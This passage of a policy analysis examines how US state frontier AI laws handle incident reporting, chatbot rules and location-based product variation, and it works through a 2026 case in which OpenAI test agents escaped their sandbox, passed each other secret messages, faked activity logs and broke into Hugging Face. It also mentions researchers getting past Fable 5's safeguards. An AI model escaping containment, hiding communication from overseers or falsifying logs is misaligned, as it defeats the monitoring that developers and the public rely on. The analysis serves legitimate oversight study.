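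Companies apply the same safety framework nationwide, but only three attorneys general can enforce the three state laws. An Ohioan who uses the developer's model benefits from that framework and can read the same audit report as someone in Chicago. But Ohio's attorney general can't sue the developer under SB 315 for breaking the framework, and no Ohio agency has a right to the incident reports or quarterly summaries. It is unclear whether Illinois's protection against retaliation covers Ohio employees.

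The lawyers' descriptions reflect this split. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard but also warns developers to plan for state-specific requirements. Levi and colleagues call the laws part of an emerging patchwork. KPMG (2026) poses "De Facto National Standard?" as a question and notes that federal action might displace some of the laws. These firms all sell compliance advice, which clients have reason to buy whether the rules are uniform or fragmented. Judging by the calendar, the substance of the laws is close to uniform, but the filings are fragmented.

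The claim also overstates the states' influence, because the shared rules mostly require what the major developers were already doing. Audits are different, since no state has previously required every large developer to hire an independent auditor and publish the result. The best available test of the theory will be whether they all do so in 2028 because of Illinois, which has less than 4% of the country's population. If they do, Illinois will have changed national practice in a way that California's first-year record doesn't show.

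Other states have been slow to pass similar laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill by Republican representative Sarah Lightner as the most significant frontier proposals of that summer. Michigan still has no such law, and neither does Massachusetts, whose bill CSIS compared with Michigan's and the three that passed. Writing for AEI, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, John Bailey defended mandatory transparency, which suggests that the approach has some appeal outside the Democratic states that have adopted it.

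For now, 47 states have no frontier safety law. They don't prevent a single national standard, because they have no rules that could conflict with it, but their legislators also have no part in setting it. If Illinois lawmakers later require auditors to judge the models themselves, as Wisor hopes, companies may apply the resulting standard in Ohio, even though its legislature never voted on it.

More states copying the laws would strengthen the common rules but multiply the filings. If Michigan and Massachusetts, which together have about 5% of the population, both copied Illinois, the hypothetical developer would send its four quarterly summaries to five offices instead of three. If all fifty states did so, it would send 200 copies a year of the same four documents, which is tedious but cheap. But fifty separate audits at $1.92 million each would cost $96 million a year, close to the $100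 million training cost in New York's original bill. One audit could serve every state only if each accepted the others' auditors and reports, and SB 315 doesn't require Illinois to accept an audit that another state has approved.

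## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 under three reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The intrusion looked very much like a critical safety incident, but California officials concluded that SB 53, the only state frontier AI law then in force, did not require OpenAI to report it.

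### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could hack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI meant each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) to have no internet access and no contact with the others. The agents found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

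An agent left the first message on May 12, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Agents caused an outage on July 4, and the staff who dealt with it did not understand what the messages meant. They erased the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the affected service, and then resumed testing. The agents were communicating again by July 8. On July 10 they obtained working Hugging Face credentials, and over the following weekend they spread through several of the company's internal systems.

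Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI had a security alert on July 19, connected the two events on July 20, and announced its involvement the next day.

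On August 26, OpenAI published its detailed account, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an independent report. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, ending on July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it responded.

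Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. The Indian Express (September 2026) reported in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" that Google's models had broken out too.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

The three state laws require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". The text that replaced New York's original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition, and Illinois copied it too. Any of four events qualifies:

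- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

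OpenAI clearly lost control of its models for several days, but this didn't count because nobody was hurt. A theft of weights wouldn't have counted either, for the same reason, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe one. The intrusion was the kind of event that could qualify as a catastrophic risk, because models that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it came nowhere near the thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage, and the laws don't count a fall in a company's share value as damage.

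That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack the software it gave them, so it falls outside the exclusion, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring.

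The state's best answer is that the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. But OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. No court has decided how large an increase in risk is material. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting the intrusion, but a more cautious company could reasonably have reported it.

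Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The two detailed reports came out 16 days later, but the office kept its view, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

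### How injury became the test

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the July 2025 version of SB 53 required companies to report any theft or unauthorized modification of model weights that could lead to safety risks. An amendment on September 5 limited the duty to cases of injury or death. A California Legislature analysis describes the bill's changes as reducing some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Senator Wiener's office told the newspaper it could not explain why the amendments were made or who had made them.

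A narrow definition spares officials many minor reports, and companies don't have to guess which near misses might have ended badly. But the state may hear of a danger only after it has injured someone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, pointed out that anyone who fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away.

New York's original bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It required developers to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and it addressed models acting without a user's request and losses of human control. It would still have been the law in July if New York hadn't replaced it in March. By adopting California's definition, New York gave up the only state rule under which OpenAI would probably have had to file a report. OpenAI could have argued that it didn't develop,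 deploy or operate the research model in New York, but that would have been much harder to argue for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The EU's code of practice is broader too. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is injured. If that rule applied, OpenAI had until July 25 to tell the EU's AI Office, counting from the day it linked its models to the intrusion. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it reported by then, because the code doesn't require developers to publish these reports.

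### An incident that qualifies, hour by hour

Suppose that in June 2027 a San Francisco developer is testing an agent built on a model it sells across the United States and the EU. The agent gets out of the test environment and into the computers of a warehouse in Nevada, where it interferes with robotic forklifts. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, June 8, a forklift breaks a worker's arm. The developer's monitoring software flags an unexpected outside connection at 6 a.m. At 10 a.m., an engineer matches the agent's logs to the accident and sees that copies of the agent are still running on the warehouse's computers.

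The event is a critical safety incident because the developer has lost control of a frontier model and a person has suffered bodily injury, which can be as little as one broken arm. It qualifies even though the accident happened in Nevada, which has no frontier AI law, because the definition doesn't say where the injury must occur.

| Deadline | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, June 9, 10 a.m. | A warning of imminent danger, under the 24-hour rule in all three states | Police or a public safety agency in Nevada |
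| Friday, June 11, 10 a.m. | An incident report, under the 72-hour rules | New York's DIGIT office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| Sunday, June 13 | An initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, under the EU code's five-day rule | The EU's AI Office |
| Wednesday, June 23 | An incident report, under the 15-day rule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then within 60 days | Progress reports and a final report, under the EU code | The EU's AI Office |

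The 24-hour rule applies here because the agent still controls machinery that could crush somebody. The laws require the developer to disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, such as the Nevada police or the state's workplace safety agency. If the developer had already shut the agent down, there would probably be no imminent danger, so the 24-hour rule would not apply.

SB 53 makes its 15-day reporting duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's act has similar wording. A developer might therefore argue that its call to the Nevada police replaced the written reports. Relying on that reading would be unwise, because it would leave the California and New York offices uninformed about the most dangerous incidents.

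The EU code requires a report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to a person's health. If the agent had shut down part of a European power grid, the EU report would have been due on June 10, a day before New York's. A procedure built around the 72-hour rule alone would miss the EU deadline.

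A single procedure can meet all these deadlines. The developer records when anyone on its staff first has good reason to suspect a qualifying incident, and counts every deadline from then. If people are still in danger, it calls the local authorities the same day. Within 48 hours it sends New York, Illinois and California the one-page report they require, noting whether the incident involved internal use of the model. For the EU it adds the chain of events that led to the incident and its response so far. It doesn't have to finish its investigation first, because New York lets developers file an amended report when they learn more.

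Under this procedure, California gets its report about 13 days early. The developer has to give New York and Illinois an account of the incident within 72 hours, even if it might prefer to use California's extra time to check its facts, since it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, their 72-hour deadline will therefore become the de facto national standard for reporting incidents, and California's 15-day deadline will matter very little.

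### What a single procedure leaves different

The developer in the example has to notify six recipients, counting the Nevada authority. It could send them nearly the same text, but through separate official channels.

Whether a report stays confidential depends on who holds it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. A state without a frontier AI law has no such exemption for the 24-hour warning, so a journalist might be able to get a Nevada police department's copy under Nevada's public-records rules. New York's office may pass a report to any other government body and must consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue the developer that filed it. SB 53 lets California officials share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own agencies.

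The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose the engineer in the example only suspected a connection on Tuesday, and a forensic team confirmed it on Thursday afternoon. If the suspicion was reasonable, New York's deadline would still be Friday morning. The developer could argue that California's 15 days began on Thursday, which would move that deadline to June 25.

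It is harder to say whose knowledge starts the reporting periods. If the July intrusion had been reportable and the periods had started on July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, its report would have been due on July 23 under New York's rule and August 4 under California's. OpenAI told the public on July 21. But one of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. If a state had received a report then, it could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem. The present laws would have required that report only if those early signs already counted as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

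A report to the state would also have contained much less than OpenAI eventually published. The required contents fit on a page, and the public wouldn't have seen them. A broader definition would therefore be most useful for incidents that a company would rather not disclose. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often those happen. Mission Local, citing Reuters, described one in which OpenAI agents took over a German website in May, and which stayed undisclosed for months.

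### Investigations without a reportable incident

States could investigate without an incident report. In August, attorneys general from 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, and on August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the company had "released" an experimental model that operated without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had only tested the model internally. Neither Alabama nor Pennsylvania has a frontier AI law, so their demands had to rest on other powers.

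California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office is also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complies with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

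In mid-November Bonta filed his unfair-competition and nuisance suit, which alleges that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. The state's most serious response to the intrusion therefore doesn't seem to depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, and states without a frontier AI law may have similar general statutes. But officials can investigate or sue only after they learn of an incident, and they learned of this one because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it.

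### Calls to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to widen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, counting a model's conduct only if it could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential data.

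That wording fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely. It would not cover the weeks in which agents misused OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI isn't a third party. It probably also wouldn't cover another incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Both would be useful early warnings.

OpenAI wrote that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, the company monitored many of its training runs but not these evaluations. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Both findings are OpenAI's own, and the company tuned its monitor knowing what had gone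 wrong, so the monitor might be worse at catching a new kind of misbehavior.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, said stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. The objection is fairly weak if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but stronger if they apply to every frontier developer, as the incident-reporting rule does.

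Wiener's position hardened over the summer. Soon after the July disclosure, he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. By September, he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the incident and that the critics who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits.

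In early September, Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the lawmakers behind the other two states' acts, in asking the leading companies to agree on a common pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying the pact would not replace government action. The three did not propose a common amendment to their definitions of a critical safety incident, and the pact would not change what companies must report.

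No amendment to the definition is known to have passed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the California legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In September it backed four California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes them as covering independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening against biological threats. None of those subjects is incident reporting. The next legislature convenes on December 7, 2026, and could take up the definition along with the safety standards the governor's office proposed in November.

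### If one state widens its definition first

If California adopted OpenAI's wording in 2027 while New York and Illinois kept the present definition, a developer would have to monitor its training and testing for attacks on other companies. Because it trains one model for the whole country, the monitoring would protect people in every state, and the developer would have no reason to build a separate version for California. But only California would be entitled to a report of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

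The developer could voluntarily send the same page to New York and Illinois, but its lawyers would probably advise against it. New York's form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and under New York law it doesn't. The company would also be giving a description of its own failure to an office that must consider forwarding it to the attorney general.

States might also widen their definitions differently. If New York covered every escape from a test environment and California covered only intrusions into other companies, a developer would have to report the GitHub incident in New York but not in California. It would also have to classify each event under two definitions. This difference of form is manageable while incidents are rare, but a company that runs thousands of agents might have to classify events every day.

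New York may be able to act first without a new law. The DIGIT office can't rewrite the statute's definition, but it might use its power under section 1429 to require developers to report near misses as a separate category. A developer could object that the section's examples mostly concern incidents that already qualify, and the office could point to the words "including but not limited to". From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act. In California, a wider definition would need a bill.

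### Sharing reports between states

If states end up with different definitions, they could share the reports they receive. The financial regulators' platform that Narayan proposes using would let them exchange confidential documents securely. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of a financial regulator and the act already lets the office send reports to other government bodies. In deciding whether to send them, the office may consider factors including the severity of an incident, any continuing risk, and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

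In the warehouse example, Nevada officials would have received only a warning from the developer. Through the shared platform, they could also read New York's written report. Officials in Ohio or Texas could read it too if they wanted to know whether the same agent might appear there.

Confidentiality could be an obstacle. New York's act exempts shared reports from New York's public-records law, but it can't exempt copies held in Nevada from Nevada's. Unless the platform's rules or the receiving state's law protected the copies, developers might write their reports as vaguely as possible. State agencies can share only the reports they receive, so the platform would not have carried one on the Hugging Face intrusion, which no state law in force clearly required anyone to report. New York's office may also share the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. From 2027, other states could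 learn from those summaries about dangerous behavior in unreleased models, even when it injures nobody, if the developer has assessed the risk and describes it candidly.

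## Chatbots and models offered differently by place

Chatbot laws affect the product itself, because they govern what a chatbot may do in conversation with someone in the state, whereas differing rules on incident reports change only what a developer sends to state offices, which customers don't see. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, describes frontier laws settling on one template while chatbots become a focus of the growing patchwork of state laws. Some companies have responded to chatbot laws by leaving a state, and others have changed their product for everyone.

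### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois passed one of the strictest chatbot laws, which took effect when it became law on August 1, 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy "to the public in this State" unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for billing, scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions. A state department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

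Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, closed to new users in Illinois within days of the state's ban on AI therapy. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported on August 6 that people there could not set up a profile and saw a notice ending "we've decided not to operate in Illinois." AEI quoted the same notice, in which Ash said the state was still working out its policies, although the ban was already in force. Around the beginning of October, Fortune (2025) reported that the app was urging people who downloaded it in Illinois to email their legislators about "misguided legislation". The withdrawal therefore lasted for at least the law's first two months. Ash restricted access in Illinois, and there is no sign that it changed its model or its service in other states.

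Applying the Illinois rule everywhere would have ended Ash's business, whereas by leaving Illinois it gave up a state with just under 4% of the country's population. When one state bans a product's whole purpose, companies will almost never voluntarily follow that ban in the other 49.

Earkick, another mental-health chatbot, was described on its website as "Your empathetic AI counselor" and is now described as a "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday. The new wording fits an exemption in the Illinois act for self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, though Earkick may have had other reasons for the change. Because the website is the same across the country, any rewording for Illinois applies nationally.

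Whether the act applies depends more on what a company offers than on what its model can do. If a user in Illinois asked both Ash and ChatGPT for help with panic attacks and got much the same advice, Ash would be offering therapy. OpenAI probably would not be, because it sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, even though the act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. In a message to its Illinois users, Ash complained that the law left general chatbots alone. It is less clear whether the act applies when a user tells a general chatbot to act as a therapist. To be safe, the company could instruct the model to decline such requests in Illinois, which would not require new weights.

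### Companion chatbots

Quartz (2026) identified four approaches in a July guide to six states' rules on mental-health chatbots. Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy. Utah allowed the chatbots if companies disclosed that they were AI and promised to keep users' data private. New York required chatbots to detect users at risk of self-harm and direct them to crisis help. Texas and Pennsylvania passed no new law and pursued companies under existing consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules. A therapy chatbot that complies with Utah's rules can therefore still be illegal in Illinois.

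New York's rule, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Operators must watch for signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol for handling talk of suicide. Operators must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

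A company can satisfy both states with one product that reminds every user, at the start and every three hours, that the companion is AI, suggests a break each time, and responds to signs of self-harm in every state. The reminder costs almost nothing to build, but it interrupts the illusion that some customers pay for, so a company might prefer to show it only in New York. Limiting the crisis response to certain states would be much harder to defend. A company that ignored a suicidal teenager in Ohio while helping one in New York would face the kind of anger ChoicePoint did when it warned only Californians.

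Large companies have so far made their best-known changes nationally, and not only because of these laws. In August 2025, before either law was in force, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would prompt users to take a break during long sessions, Axios reported. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced in late October that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. The ban covered all fifty states, though neither California's SB 243, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, nor New York's law required it. The company was also facing lawsuits from families and questions from regulators.

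Illinois and New York laws nearly conflict over the tools therapists use. A practice with licensed therapists in both states might give patients an app to talk to between sessions. If the app counted as a companion, New York would require it to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect mental states or hold therapeutic conversations. The practice could offer the app in New York but not in Illinois, without changing the model.

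### How a service changes its behavior by location

A hypothetical companion app runs on the same model weights everywhere. When a user in Chicago opens it, the software has to work out where she is before the model sees her first message.

The software looks up the internet address of her phone's request in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. The company may also have a billing ZIP code or, if she has allowed it, her phone's own location. It needs a rule for cases where these conflict, such as a phone in Chicago that belongs to a customer with an Ohio billing address. Breach-notice laws depend on where a person lives, but the Illinois therapy act refers to the public "in this State", which leaves unclear whether a visitor counts. A cautious company would apply the stricter of the two states' policies.

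The software next looks up the policy for that state. The company's lawyers and engineers might have agreed on the following one.

| Where the software places the user | System instructions | Filters | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Never act as a therapist; refer requests for treatment to a licensed professional | Block replies that diagnose or propose treatment | Hide the "counselor" character |
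| New York | National default | Detect signs of self-harm and show a crisis line | AI reminder at the start and every three hours |
| California | National default | Detect signs of self-harm; block sexual material for known minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors |
| Ohio | National default | National default | National default |

The software then applies the policy by placing the Illinois instructions ahead of the woman's message, and the model receives both as one text. A model's reply depends on its weights and on all the text it receives, so the same weights can produce different answers in Chicago and Columbus. If the woman asks the companion to treat her depression, it suggests finding a therapist. A user in Columbus who sends the same message might get a week of breathing exercises.

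System instructions are the easiest layer to change, but a persistent user can sometimes get the model to ignore them. A filter adds a second barrier. A classifier might score each draft reply from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles treatment, and the software could block anything above 0.5 in Illinois and above 0.9 elsewhere. Lowering the threshold blocks more violations but also more harmless replies, such as advice to get some sleep. Features are the most reliable layer because ordinary software controls them. If the app doesn't list the counselor character in Illinois, nobody there can select it.

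Finally, the software logs what it did. A useful record would include the state it chose, the clue it relied on, the policy version, and any filter that was triggered. The company can use this record to find its own mistakes and to answer a regulator who asks why a resident of Springfield received therapy in March. Operators will also need some records to meet California's requirement, from July 2027, to report how many crisis referrals they make each year. But a log that links a person's location to conversations about depression is dangerous if it leaks. The company could reduce the danger by keeping only the state and the policy version, and deleting the address.

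Staff have to recheck every policy whenever the company releases a new model, so the company could save work by moving the New York and California rules into the national default. It would then have only the default and an Illinois exception to check, instead of four policies.

### Where the borders leak

Even a small error rate can wrongly restrict many people when most users live outside the restricted state. If the app has a million American users, 40,000 of them in Illinois, and its software recognizes 90% of those but mistakes 1% of everyone else for Illinoisans, it would fail to restrict 4,000 people in Illinois. It would also wrongly restrict 9,600 people elsewhere, about a fifth of everyone restricted. Many of the errors would probably occur near the border, where, for example, a phone in Hammond, Indiana, may connect through equipment in Chicago.

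If Illinois treated each missed user as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $40 million. The state has to consider harm and circumstances, so a company that had tried in good faith to comply would probably pay far less. Still, the uncertainty helps explain why a small company might stop serving a state entirely. It would still rely on the same imperfect location check, but a company that turns away everyone it identifies as being in Illinois can argue more convincingly that it isn't offering therapy to the public there.

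Some users will hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere, so a user in Chicago can appear to be in Denver. Companies can buy lists of VPN addresses and block them, but that would also block people who use a VPN for work. A journalist can also use a VPN to compare what an app tells users in two states, so state-by-state differences in an app are easier to expose than most of what frontier developers do.

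When a developer sells to other businesses, it may see only their servers, not the people using the model. It could require its customers to send each user's state with every request, or to agree by contract to enforce the state's rules. Either way, it would depend on the customer's honesty and location data, and a cloud platform that resells the model adds another company to the chain. Chatbot laws mostly avoid this difficulty by regulating whoever operates the app, who usually knows more about its users. The difficulty would remain under a rule that regulated the model's developer instead.

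A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over where and how people run it. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own computer and choose the system instructions and filters, so the developer has no server on which to check the user's location. A developer could refuse downloads from Illinois, but someone in Indiana could pass on a copy, and no one can recall copies already in the state. Licenses can set geographic limits. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, withholds the rights to them from people and companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may still use products that others build with them. Such a term can deter a large company with lawyers, but it won't stop an individual.

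A developer can therefore follow a state rule about how an open model behaves only by building the required behavior into the weights before release, which applies the rule to everyone in the world. Even then, anyone who fully controls the weights can train the safeguards away, as Thomas Woodside pointed out about stolen models. Open-weight models are the clearest case of a product that can't vary by state, but they are also the case where a strict state gets the least protection from its rule.

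### The order to separate users by nationality

In June 2026 the federal government tried to limit foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. On June 12, three days after launching them, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before it could export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

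Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so describing the order as a ban on people who were not US citizens simplifies it slightly. A green-card holder would normally have kept access, while a colleague on a work visa in the same Houston office would have lost it. Internet and billing addresses can't distinguish those two people. Only an identity check could, and Anthropic had no system for checking all its customers' documents.

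Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. As a result, the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

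The government was worried about a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners very little of what the report described, since at least one of the alternatives came from a foreign company.

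The legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government had not published it. Anthropic objected to the process but complied.

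The government began to restore access two weeks later. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic didn't have to check these users' citizenship, because access depended on which organization's account they used. A company can enforce that distinction precisely, since it already knows its business customers. The approach is far less suitable for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use, and the letter left the restrictions on that model in place.

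Lutnick lifted all the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for future ones, and report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The classifier applies to Fable 5's users generally, wherever they live, although the original demand was to treat foreigners differently.

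Customers had Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19. Legion, a legal technology startup with employees in Canada, sued the US government, arguing that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, the Miami Herald reported. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company that builds such controls will find it easier to obey the next order of this kind, which may make a government more willing to issue one.

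State laws are simpler to handle in one respect, because a company can estimate a person's location much more easily than their nationality. The amount of notice also matters. Anthropic had hours and risked prosecution if it let the wrong person through, while Ash had days, faced civil penalties, and could tolerate a rough check. A state that wants developers to apply its rule only to its own residents should give them a few months to prepare, or cautious developers may switch the product off for everyone.

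### Whether a state version is a new model

A state-specific chatbot could also need its own transparency report under the frontier laws if it counted as a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. This matters for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run chatbots on their own models.

The laws don't define "substantially modified" and leave large developers to set the criteria in their frameworks. The definition of a frontier model may hint that a modification has to change the model's weights, since it counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and the named examples both change the weights. On that reading, a service that only adds an instruction, a filter or a reminder for Illinois has modified the product but not the model.

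However, the same weights with different filters could arguably count as a different model under California's law. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs from its input, and a system could include the filters around the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lend that reading some support, since Anthropic considered the difference in their safeguards important enough to keep Mythos 5 from the public. If a developer removed its biological-weapons filter in one state, the published summary of the model's catastrophic risks would no longer describe what people there were using. Even if the developer owed no new report, leaving the old one uncorrected could break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

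The likeliest test is therefore whether the change affects catastrophic risk, and chatbot rules rarely do. Four hypothetical changes for Illinois users would probably come out as follows:

- A reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI changes neither the weights nor the risk, so it needs no report.
- An instruction not to act as a therapist changes the answers to some questions but has no bearing on weapons or cyberattacks. It needs no report either.
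- A version fine-tuned to refuse therapy has different weights. The developer would have to apply the criteria in its framework, and should rerun at least some of its dangerous-capability tests.
- A version with a weaker cybersecurity filter has the same weights but a higher risk. The developer would be wise to publish a report.

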